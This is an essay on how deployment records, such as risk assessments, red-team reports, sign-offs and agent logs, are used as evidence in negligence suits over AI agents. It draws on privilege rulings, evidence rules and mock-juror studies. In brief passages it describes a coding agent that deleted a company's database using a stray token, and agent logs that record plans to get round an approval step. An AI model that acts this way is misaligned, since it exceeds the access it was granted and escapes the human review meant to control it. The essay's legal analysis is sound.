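Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, so copying a lawyer into an email does not by itself make the email privileged. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). An engineer who has told the company's lawyer that the agent searches for spare tokens can refuse to describe that conversation, but must answer truthfully if asked whether the agent does so.

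Work-product protection covers documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. It is weaker than privilege in that a court can order a company to hand over factual material if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Companies sometimes hire testers or investigators through a law firm, hoping to get one or both protections.

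After a data breach, the American bank Capital One put its outside investigator under the direction of its lawyers. The bank had had a contract with the security firm Mandiant since 2015 to investigate any incident, and it paid Mandiant from a fund for "business critical" expenses. In July 2019 the bank confirmed the breach and hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. Four days later, the bank and its lawyers signed a letter with Mandiant that kept the same kinds of work and payment terms but required Mandiant to take direction from the lawyers and deliver its report to them. Customers began suing within a week. Mandiant finished the report in September, and it went from the lawyers to the bank's board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. In December the bank relabelled Mandiant's fees as legal expenses, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

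Customers suing Capital One over a data breach asked for Mandiant's report, and the bank claimed work-product protection. A magistrate judge ruled against the bank in May 2020, and Judge Anthony Trenga of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia upheld that decision on 25 June in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*. For the report to be protected, litigation had to be a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote it, and the bank had to show that Mandiant would not have written much the same report anyway. Capital One easily met the first requirement. It failed the second because Mandiant's tasks were the same before and after the lawyers became involved, and the report's wide circulation suggested that the bank needed it for business and regulatory reasons. The customers later settled, and the court gave final approval to the settlement in *In re Capital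 One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2022).

A red-team report written before release would usually have a weaker claim to protection than Mandiant's. Because nobody has been harmed yet, litigation is merely possible, so the company would fail the first part of the test. It would also struggle with the second, since leading developers test their models whether or not they expect a lawsuit.

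Capital One complained that the ruling would discourage companies from keeping an investigator on retainer. Judge Trenga answered that they could protect a report by using a different firm, a different scope of work or a separate team. Other courts had protected reports for Target, which ran an ordinary investigation alongside a separate one for its lawyers, and for Experian, which had not given the full report to its own incident team. A company whose agent had deleted a database could likewise have its engineers find and fix the fault while a separate expert advised its lawyers on liability. But the engineers' report would still be open to discovery, and it would probably be the one that explained what went wrong.

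Secrecy also has a drawback for a company that tested well, because the company generally can't show the jury the favorable parts of a confidential report and withhold the rest. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a company that deliberately waives protection by giving one report to a federal agency may have to produce others on the same subject if fairness requires it.

Some defendants have asked for a separate self-critical analysis privilege, arguing that companies will stop examining themselves honestly if opponents can read the results. A federal judge in Washington protected a hospital's staff reviews on this basis in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), but most courts have rejected the privilege or kept it very narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The Ninth Circuit held that any such privilege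 would not cover routine safety reviews made before an accident, because companies have plenty of other reasons to carry them out, including avoiding lawsuits. Pre-release red-teaming looks very much like these reviews.

### Repairs made after the harm

After PocketOS lost its data, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used to delete it. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 would stop PocketOS from using that change to prove that Railway had been negligent or that its system was defective. The usual reason for the rule is that companies should not hesitate to fix a danger for fear the fix will count against them. In *How Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures Matters*, Chao and Santos (2019) give a second reason, keeping hindsight bias out of jury decisions, but add that plaintiffs often get around the rule.

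Courts generally don't allow repairs made after a harm as proof of fault, but this rule has exceptions. PocketOS could mention Railway's later fix if Railway disputed that a delay had been feasible, or to contradict a Railway witness. The rule also applies only to measures taken after the harm, as the notes to North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* explain, so the jury could hear about the delay that Railway's dashboard already had. Most federal appeals courts also limit the rule to the defendant's own repairs. If PocketOS sued Cursor alone, Cursor could probably tell the jury about Railway's fix to shift the blame.

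The rule doesn't define "measure", and McQuillan (2023) complains in *Limiting Limited Liability* that courts have reached different results. The treatise chapter *§ 13.03 "Remedial Measures" Defined* includes safety devices, new company rules, discipline, changed warnings and product redesigns, but generally leaves out reviews and studies made after an accident. On that reading, if a developer retrained its model, the rule would protect the retraining but not the investigation that led to it. A jury could also probably read the post in which Abdelwahab conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which token to choose.

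State rules on admitting later safety measures as evidence vary. California's courts do not apply theirs to strict product liability claims, so they can admit evidence of a developer's later redesign in those cases. In Texas, a manufacturer's written notice to a purchaser about a defect is admissible to prove the defect, under *Rule 407 Texas Rules of Evidence*. If a developer emailed its customers to warn them that its agent was deleting data, the email might be used as evidence against it in a Texas court. It should still send the email, because failing to warn them would be worse.

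### How a record reaches the jury

Jurors may never see a document obtained in discovery. The judge can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence, or admit it and tell the jury to consider it for only one purpose.

The rule against hearsay also treats the two sides differently. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers as proof that what it says is true, and judges generally exclude it. But a plaintiff may use a defendant's own statements against it, including most of what employees write as part of their jobs. A company that wants to rely on its own risk assessment usually has to show that the assessment is a business record, meaning that someone with knowledge made it as part of a regular practice, at or near the time of the events it describes. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court excluded a train driver's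 statement about a crash because the railroad had taken it mainly for use "in litigating, not in railroading".

Sending tests through lawyers creates a further problem, because the more a company makes a red-team report look like preparation for a lawsuit, the harder it will be to get the report admitted as an ordinary business record. The company could still offer the report to show what its managers had been told, because that use does not depend on the report being true.

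### Risk assessments

A risk assessment is often the best evidence of what the people who built or deployed an agent were thinking. The company can use it to show that they considered the danger before the harm happened, but the plaintiff can use the same document to show that they knew about it.

Suppose a payments company wrote a risk assessment three weeks before it launched an agent. The company estimated a 1% chance each year of a large payment to the wrong account, with a loss of $2 million. A second check on new payees would have halved that chance and reduced the expected loss by $10,000 a year, but it would have cost $15,000, so the company left it out. The company applied the Hand formula before it knew what would happen. A company with no assessment would have to reconstruct that reasoning for the trial, and jurors might doubt that anyone had thought of it at the time.

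The plaintiff would then examine the numbers behind the assessment. If the 1% came from a manager's guess, and the company's own tests had suggested 3%, the check would have saved $30,000 and the same document would prove that the company should have paid for it. The defence can seldom point to an agreed method for producing such numbers. Choi (2024) notes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that NIST's framework leaves the choice of thresholds to "human judgment" and that, according to the framework, experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks. The assessment would also prevent the company from arguing that it could not have foreseen the loss. Defendants have a separate reason to worry about such documents because experiments on mock jurors suggest how people react to a company that has put a price on a danger.

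### Red-team reports

A red-team report is evidence both that a company made an effort to find problems and that it knew about the ones listed. If testers made 40 findings and the company fixed 34 before launch, its lawyer would emphasize those fixes, while the plaintiff's lawyer would look for the finding that resembled the accident. If that finding was among the six unfixed, the other fixes would not help the company much.

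Neither an unfixed finding nor a rejected safeguard proves a lack of care. The company may have limited the agent's access instead, and a note made at the time would be good evidence of that. The finding must also be relevant. If a jury is deciding whether a coding agent's access to a database was reasonable, the judge should exclude a finding that the agent could be talked into writing insulting poems. That finding has no bearing on the risk that the agent would delete data, and it might make jurors dislike the defendant.

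Plaintiffs will read a report's description of the testing as closely as its findings. The report may record that the testers asked for six weeks and got two, or that they tested a version without email access when customers received one with it. A developer that used an outside red team might try to blame the team for missing a danger. That argument is stronger if the developer gave the testers the real system and enough time, and weaker if the developer had declined to pay for the missing test.

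### Sign-offs

A sign-off shows that the company had a process for deciding and that somebody used it. The rules of evidence allow an organisation to prove what it did on one occasion by showing its routine practice, so a company that always requires approval can use that practice to support a disputed record. The plaintiff can also use the name on the form to decide whom to question first. Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness in the course of their work, so the signer will rarely have to pay personally, but may have to explain under oath what they read before signing.

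A manager who approves an agent "subject to removal of long-lived tokens" has treated that precaution as necessary. If the tokens are not removed, the unmet condition is therefore worse for the company than an unfinished action in a risk assessment, and the plaintiff would hardly need an expert to argue that the company fell short.

The sign-off matters most for punitive damages. To get them, a plaintiff generally has to prove more than carelessness, for example that the defendant knew of a serious danger and consciously disregarded it. A signature accepting a known risk helps to prove knowledge, but accepting a small risk for good reasons is not conscious disregard. The signer's rank can matter too. In California, a plaintiff who wants punitive damages from a company must show by clear and convincing evidence that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the misconduct, authorised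 it or later approved it. A vice-president's signature on a release form could therefore be enough where a team leader's might not.

Shareholders may also use the same record. Under the *Caremark* decision (1996) in Delaware, whose law governs many large American companies, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore the warnings it produces. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people, because the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A Delaware judge held in 2023 that senior officers owe a similar duty.

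Such shareholder claims are hard to win because they require proof of bad faith, and any money normally goes to the company, not to the people it injured. But an AI developer's board would be safer with minutes showing that it had discussed the red team's worst findings and decided what to do about them. If the minutes showed that directors had received the findings and moved on to the next item, shareholders would probably use them as evidence against the directors.

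### Agent logs

A log records what the agent did, whereas risk assessments, red-team reports and sign-offs record what people expected or decided. *Decoding Duty of Care in the Agentic AI Era* (Das, 2026) recommends that the log include the agent's identity, the user it was working for, the tools it used, the data it sent outside and its reasoning for each action, and that nobody be able to alter it afterwards. Das is an executive at Qualys, a security company that sells compliance products and so benefits from this advice, but the advice is sensible anyway. If a defendant's engineers could have edited the log, the defendant will face questions about whether they did.

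Log entries that record a model's reasoning deserve less trust than entries that record events, such as which token authorised a deletion and when. The written reasoning may be incomplete or misleading, for much the same reason that the PocketOS agent's confession was weak evidence. It may still be useful as evidence of notice, because a developer whose logs repeatedly contained plans to get round an approval step would have trouble claiming that it could not have known.

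Federal courts may get a rule for some of this material. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reviewed a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standard for expert opinions to certain machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The rule probably wouldn't cover a bare record of the commands an agent ran, but an AI system's analysis of why the agent ran them looks much more like an opinion.

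A log is most powerful as evidence when it conflicts with the paperwork. Suppose the risk assessment relies on a person reviewing every deletion, and the sign-off accepts the remaining risk on that basis. If the log shows 400 approvals in one afternoon, most of them within two seconds of the request, the review that both documents relied on barely happened. If the log instead showed that the reviewer had refused 30 requests that week, it would support both documents better than a witness could.

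### What makes a record persuasive

Courts have no scoring system for deployment records, but four features tend to give one weight. The examples here are for a coding agent.

| Feature | Weak version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Written before the harm | An assessment created the day after the deletion | One saved three weeks before launch, with its edit history |
| Specific to the deployment | A supplier's template about "AI risks" | A list of the credentials this agent can reach |
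| Tied to a decision | A report that the approver never opened | A finding that delayed the launch or removed a permission |
| Followed up | An action still marked "open" after eight months | A completed fix with the result of a second test |

Follow-up is probably the most important of these for a company that has found a real danger. The first three make it easier to prove that the company understood the danger, which helps the plaintiff if the company then did nothing about it. Timing is the easiest to check, since electronic files usually record when they were created and changed. A backdated assessment would be far more damaging than none, because it would give jurors a reason to distrust everything else the company produced.

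### Recent cases against technology companies

No court has yet tested these documents in a case about an AI agent, but plaintiffs are using similar ones against chatbot and social media companies. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his death at 16. They allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Even if the parents prove the short timetable, they will have to connect it to the harm by showing that longer testing would probably have revealed the danger and that OpenAI would then have changed the product.

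School districts suing Meta over social media alleged in a filing made public in November 2025 that the company had stopped a 2020 internal study called Project Mercury after it found that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The dispute shows why a company should record its reasons for ending research. A note about the flaws written in 2020 would be more convincing than an explanation given after the lawsuit began.

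State governments have made a similar accusation. Their lawyer told a federal jury in California in August 2026 that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class, according to Law360's *'Profits Won'*. Twenty-nine states sued in 2023, and California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial first, as ABC7 Los Angeles reported in *Opening arguments set to begin in Meta's federal trial over child safety* (2026). The sums are disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Meta social media trial*, traced a figure of $1.4 trillion to Meta, whereas California's lawyer had told the court $193 billion. The jury is advisory, so the judge makes the final decision, and no decision had come to light by early December.

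In March 2026 a state jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent after seeing internal emails and studies from both companies. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or K.G.M., said that she became addicted to social media as a child and that it made her mental health worse. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, presented the documents and said that one of them, a Meta survey of teenagers and parents called Project Myst, had found that parental supervision made little difference to compulsive use. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

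The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would do the same. Meta also said it would appeal a $375 million penalty that a New Mexico jury had imposed the day before the Los Angeles verdict. When the next Los Angeles case reached jury selection in the autumn, Meta settled, leaving Snap as the only defendant, as Law360 reported in *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*.

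California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the jurors in Kaley's case must have concluded that the companies were worse than careless. They may well have found evidence of that in the internal documents, but jurors don't have to give reasons, so we can't tell from the verdict which documents persuaded them.

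## How jurors respond to a company that analysed the risk

Researchers can test how a company's documents affect jurors by describing the same accident to many people and changing only what the company had written down. In the best-known experiments of this kind, the economist Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish a company for having weighed a danger against the cost of removing it, as they seemed to have done to several American carmakers.

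### The Pinto and the Malibu

In 1972 a car hit the back of a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. Its driver died and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

Ford had compared the costs and benefits of a change to its vehicles' fuel systems. Viscusi (2015) reports in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that the change would have cost $11 a vehicle, or $137.5 million in total, and that Ford put the benefits at $49.6 million. Ford valued each burn death at $200,000, about what courts awarded for accidental deaths. The analysis concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and Ford had prepared it because it expected a new safety regulation. The analysis still became famous as proof that the company had put a price on its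 customers' lives.

General Motors had a similar document. In 1973 an engineer, Edward Ivey, also valued a death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing fatal fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that a human fatality was "really beyond value". In 1999 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of Patricia Anderson, who was burned along with her four children and a family friend when a speeding drunk driver hit their 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind and it caught fire. The plaintiffs argued that moving the fuel tank would have removed the danger for $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told Reuters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The trial judge cut the punitive award to about $1.09 billion the following month. General Motors appealed and later settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum.

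Both analyses undervalued safety. A court award for a death mainly replaces lost income, whereas economists measure what people will pay, or accept in wages, for a small change in their own risk of dying. If 10,000 workers each accept $700 a year for an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death, they accept $7 million in total for one expected death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life, and $7 million was a typical estimate around the time of the trial. Viscusi calculates that on this basis a safer Malibu tank was worth $77 a car. Converting the $7 million to 1973 prices would reduce that to about $20, still more than twice the cost of moving the tank. A sound analysis would therefore have supported the move, so the verdict cannot show how jurors treat a company whose analysis was sound.

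### Viscusi's mock jurors

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, studied how jurors respond to corporate risk analysis, using 489 people eligible for jury service. Each read one version of a story about a carmaker. In the main versions, the company kept its cars' electrical design, although changing it would have prevented ten expected deaths at a cost of $40 million, which is $400 a car or $4 million per life saved. Courts had since awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had redesigned its later cars. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much.

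The last two rows of the table come from a sequel with 206 people, which Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reported two years later.

| What the company did | Mock jurors who awarded punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; thought the risk was not significant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued each life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
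| Analysis that the company said it had never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

Mock jurors punished the company that valued a life at $3 million no less often than the company that did no analysis, and their median award against it was ten times as large. The company should have had a strong defence, because the federal road safety agency used the same figure at the time, and at that figure the new design would have cost $40 million and brought $30 million of benefit.

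Viscusi's explanation is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. If a company has valued a life at $3 million, a juror who wants it to take safety more seriously may feel that the penalty must be higher. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, he gave 353 people formulas for setting punitive damages and found a similar effect. Few arrived at the correct amount, and a figure from the plaintiff's lawyer or from news of similar awards led people to abandon the formula.

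These results give a deployer little reason to skip its risk assessment, because 85% of mock jurors also punished the company that had done no analysis. The analysis mainly affected the size of the award.

The experiment was also somewhat unfair to the jurors. Viscusi uses a figure of $7 million a life to criticise General Motors. At that value, the new design was worth $70 million and cost $40 million, so a careful company would have adopted it. Mock jurors therefore had some reason to think the carmaker had undervalued its customers' lives, although punitive damages normally require something worse than a misjudgement. The mock jurors also knew about the later redesign, which courts would often keep from a real jury under the rule on subsequent repairs.

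A more important limit is that the story began after courts had ordered compensation. The experiment therefore shows how people punish a company they have reason to think is at fault, but not whether a risk assessment would have helped the company avoid liability, which most deployers would want to know.

### Better explanations, better instructions and judges

In one of two versions that Viscusi tested in the 2002 sequel, the company said that a staff engineer had done the analysis and that the design had not drawn on it. The median award was $3 million, three times the award against a company with no analysis, so disowning the analysis looks like a poor defence.

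In the other version, the company explained that similar studies had led it to strengthen its doors and add stability controls, and that it had rejected this change in favour of others that might save more lives for less money. The median award fell to $1 million, and 76% of mock jurors wanted to punish the company, the lowest share in either study. The explanation seems to have undone most of the damage the analysis caused. It is much less clear that the company did better than it would have with no analysis, because with about 100 people in a group, the difference between 85% without analysis and 76% here could easily be chance.

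The wording of a risk analysis can also count against a company. In a case about a fatal fire in a Ford Mustang II, a Georgia court quoted an internal document that called a $2 million cost difference "marginal". Economists use the word to mean "additional", but Viscusi thinks that misreading it reinforced the image of a callous company. Risk assessments for AI agents contain many similar terms, such as "acceptable" and "residual" risk, and it would be wise to explain them in ordinary words.

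Viscusi also tested model jury instructions designed to produce awards that would deter carelessness efficiently. Mock jurors were unable or unwilling to follow them.

In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi compared the jury-eligible sample with a group of state judges and found that the judges made fewer errors about damages and were less inclined to demand zero risk. But in *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, he studied almost 100 judges and found that they misinterpreted negligence rules and made systematic errors about unlikely events with large losses. Many of the worst things an agent could do are events of that kind. An English judge might therefore be more sympathetic to a company's cost estimates than an American jury would be, but the company could not be sure of that.

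### What the mock jurors may have been punishing

Viscusi put his results down partly to hindsight bias. The psychologist Robert MacCoun disagreed in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply published in the same law review. He pointed out that a test for hindsight bias compares people who know the outcome with people who don't, but everyone in Viscusi's experiment knew that people had died. Viscusi varied the company's reason for leaving the design alone, and he did not show that participants who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely.

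MacCoun suggested that jurors might be reacting to a company's reason for leaving a risk in place, because risk analysis conflicts with ordinary ideas about blame. For example, two drivers with worn brakes expose other people to the same danger. But if one never had the brakes checked, while the other did and decided that $300 was too much to pay for pedestrians' safety, most of us would blame the second driver more. The second driver would also be more exposed to punitive damages, because the test for them is conscious disregard.

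This plausibly explains why people react this way, but it justifies the reaction only if the precaution was worth taking. A company that considers 50 precautions will correctly reject some of them. If an accident happens that one of those precautions would have prevented, the rejection will look like conscious disregard, even though it was not negligent under the Hand formula.

MacCoun's other main objection was that Viscusi had surveyed individuals, whereas real jurors deliberate. Groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, so deliberation might help a defendant, but it might also hurt one. Viscusi and four co-authors collected his experiments and related studies in a 2002 book on punitive damages. In a review of that book, *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, Feigenson (2003) notes that deliberation made awards both larger and more variable. A real jury could plausibly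 judge the risk more accurately than Viscusi's participants did and still award more.

Feigenson calls the finding about cost-benefit analysis a striking contribution. He objects that the book evaluates awards by whether they deter companies efficiently and ignores retribution, another accepted purpose of punitive damages. A juror who thinks a company behaved shamefully is allowed to express that by awarding punitive damages. But the award may lead other companies to stop writing down their analyses, even if the juror didn't intend that.

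The law professor Neil Vidmar (2004) is a harsher critic. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, he argues that the book's experiments were too unlike trials to support its conclusions. The scenarios were very short and left out things a real defendant would supply, such as its own arguments and proposal for damages, and Vidmar thinks the information heavily favoured the plaintiff. He also points out that Exxon largely paid for the research and cited it in court while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Vidmar says he judges the experiments on their merits. The funding is a good reason to want someone else to repeat the results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

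According to Vidmar's figures, Florida's state courts averaged about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998. Just over 7% of these, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. A company that deploys an agent is much more likely to face an ordinary dispute about whether it took reasonable care than a punitive award. Experiments about doctors who used AI are more useful for understanding those disputes.

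### Radiologists who disagreed with an AI system

In 2025 Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published a study in the journal *NEJM AI* in which 1,334 people acted as jurors in a claim against a radiologist. Of these, 652 read about a missed brain bleed and 682 about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI system had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether participants learned its error rate. Each participant then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, from a radiology news site, gives the share who sided with the patient:

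| What participants learned about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and only 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overruled an AI that had correctly flagged the bleed, 72.9% blamed the radiologist, compared with 56.3% when there was no AI. When the AI also missed the bleed, 50.0% blamed the radiologist, but the drop from 56.3% could be due to chance.

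Telling participants that half of the AI's flags were false lowered the 72.9% figure to 48.8%, about the level without AI. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and are more forgiving of the doctor once they know it makes mistakes. But participants may have been reasoning about the evidence. A flag from an AI whose flags are often wrong is a weaker reason to change one's mind, and if an AI hardly ever clears an abnormal scan, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see.

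They may have been too forgiving, though. If half of the flags are real, a radiologist who dismisses one has an even chance of sending away a patient with a bleeding brain. Radiologists have good reason not to accept every flag when the false alarm rate is 50%, but they should still look again before dismissing one. The cancer results also suggest that the benefit of disclosing an error rate varies a good deal. Blame fell only from 78.7% to 73.1%, still above the 65.2% for a radiologist with no AI.

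The same group then tested whether blame depended on how the radiologist used the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a patient with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist saw no bleed, the patient received a drug that made the bleeding more dangerous, and irreversible brain damage followed. In one version the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The share of participants who blamed the radiologist was 74.7% (106 of 142) in the first version and 52.9% (74 of 140) in the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

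The study, which appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026, did not test why a second reading reduced blame. Reading the scan twice shows more effort, and it also shows that the radiologist had formed an independent view before disagreeing with the AI. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce blame when the AI misses the abnormality. Baird worries that doctors may feel pressure to agree with the AI to protect themselves. He says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients would then undergo needless scans and tests.

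Another group of researchers has found a milder penalty for overruling AI, which depends on the quality of the advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed 2,000 American adults about a doctor who received advice from an AI system and then made a treatment decision that harmed a patient. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

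Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave an average rating of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted it and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the averages were 5.16 and 5.03, a difference too small to matter. The 248 German doctors also rated rejecting a standard recommendation lower than accepting it (5.31 versus 6.03), so the penalty for rejecting one doesn't seem to be peculiar to American jurors.

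The lowest-rated doctor had departed from both the AI's advice and normal practice. Even that doctor's average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that many people will accept a reasoned disagreement with an AI.

### Applying the experiments to AI agents

Any conclusion about agents from the AI experiments is an inference, because all of the experiments concerned one doctor making one decision about one patient. A company that deploys an agent makes a standing decision that affects thousands of tasks, and jurors may be less forgiving of a company. Research that Vidmar cites found that jurors sometimes hold businesses to a higher standard, though they are not inherently hostile to them.

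The safest inference is that ignoring a warning will hurt a company's case. If a monitoring system had flagged the PocketOS agent's use of a stray token and an engineer had dismissed the alert, jurors would probably have judged PocketOS more harshly than if it had no monitoring. Leaving a red-team finding unfixed may well have the same effect. The effect would probably be strongest if the red team had recommended something competent engineers already do, such as using tokens with narrow permissions, because the company would then have departed from both its testers' advice and normal practice.

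Records of error rates should help explain why someone dismissed a warning. Suppose a monitor flags 200 agent actions a day and reviewers find that 196 are harmless. A reviewer who approved a harmful one would look less careless to a jury that knew this. The company would also have to explain why it relied on a monitor that raised so many false alarms, so the records would help more if they showed that someone had been trying to improve the monitor.

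The numbers that helped the radiologists described how reliable a tool was, which made a human mistake easier to understand, whereas Viscusi's carmaker was hurt by having put a price on the people it killed. Many risk assessments for agents compare money with money, as when a payments company weighs the $15,000 cost of a check against the chance of a misdirected payment, and jurors would probably find that less offensive. A hospital that used the same method to decide whether a nurse should check an agent's drug orders would be much closer to Ford's position. The hospital would be wise to record which other safety measures it had paid for instead of the nurse's check, and to value patients' lives at least as highly as regulators do, because a lower figure would be wrong as well as likely to anger jurors.

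A visible second check should also help, especially if the reviewer forms a view before seeing the machine's. Htin similarly proposes that judges write down their reasons before seeing a risk score. An agent's reviewer could record whether a deletion looked necessary before reading the agent's justification for it. But in the radiology experiment, mock jurors gave the doctor credit for looking twice even though the second reading caught nothing and the patient suffered the same brain damage. A deployer might get similar credit for a second check that its staff perform carelessly, unless the carelessness is visible in its logs.

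## How knowing the outcome changes judgments of care

Everyone in the radiology and carmaker experiments knew that somebody had been hurt, so those experiments could show how people react to a warning or a cost estimate, but not how much knowing about the harm affected their judgment. To measure that, a researcher has to tell some people the outcome, give others the same facts without it, and compare the two groups' answers.

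### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the classic experiment of this kind in 1975. His participants read about a nineteenth-century conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which could have ended in four ways. He told each of four groups that a different result had occurred, and told a fifth group nothing about the result. He then asked everyone how likely each result would have seemed beforehand. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) reports that people tended to give a higher probability to the result they had heard about. At least three of the four endings were false, so better knowledge of history cannot explain the increase.

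Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more likely once you know it happened. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision as worse because it ended badly, even when the probability is known. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters 1999) describes an experiment on outcome bias by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. They told participants that 8% of patients die from a certain heart bypass operation, then asked them to evaluate a surgeon's decision to operate. Participants rated the decision more favourably if the patient had survived, even though they all knew the risk.

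A company would have to answer these two biases differently. Good evidence about the probability might correct hindsight bias, which leads a juror to overestimate how likely the agent was to delete the database. But a juror with outcome bias may accept the company's estimate of that probability and still blame the company. Most experiments measure the combined effect of the two biases, as Wittlin (2016) notes in *Hindsight Evidence*.

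### The drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, came closest to testing an ordinary negligence claim. They based their scenario on a real case, in which two drifting ships hit a bridge in Buffalo in 1959 and ice piled up behind them until the river flooded. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, watched slides and listened to a recording that lasted about 30 minutes.

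In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and paid an operator to raise it during the shipping season. The question was whether the city should also pay an operator in winter, when the river was usually frozen, in case ice or debris caught under the bridge and caused a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the instructions told participants that the precaution was worth taking if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year. This is the Hand formula, with participants estimating only the probability.

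Each participant heard one of three versions:

- **Foresight.** A planning committee was deciding whether to hire the winter operator.
- **Hindsight.** The city had not hired one. In the bridge's first winter a barge broke loose and lodged under it with blocks of ice, the river flooded a bakery, and the bakery sued. The judge told participants to estimate the probability from what the city knew when it made its decision.
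- **Hindsight with a warning.** The trial was the same, but the judge added that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked participants to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The city's lawyer also asked them to imagine that no flood had happened.

The same actors gave practically identical testimony in every version. A meteorologist said the river had risen to dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years. Participants also saw something very like a risk assessment, a memo from the city's disaster commission that listed flooding among the bridge's hazards and recommended considering a winter operator.

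In the foresight group, 24% (6 of 25) would have hired the operator, while 56.9% of the two trial groups combined held the city liable for not hiring one. The rate was 57.7% (15 of 26) in the hindsight group and 56.0% (14 of 25) in the group that also heard the judge's warning, so the warning made almost no difference.

The experiment was small, and its participants were students who decided alone. The trial groups were also not told about the plaintiff's burden of proof, and that instruction might have helped the city. The results also leave some doubt about which bias was at work. Participants who decided against the city put the chance of a flood at about 16% on average in foresight and 18% in hindsight, while those who sided with it said about 7% in both. Some may have chosen a verdict first and then picked a number above or below 10% to support it. If so, they showed outcome bias at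 least as much as hindsight bias.

### The railroad experiments

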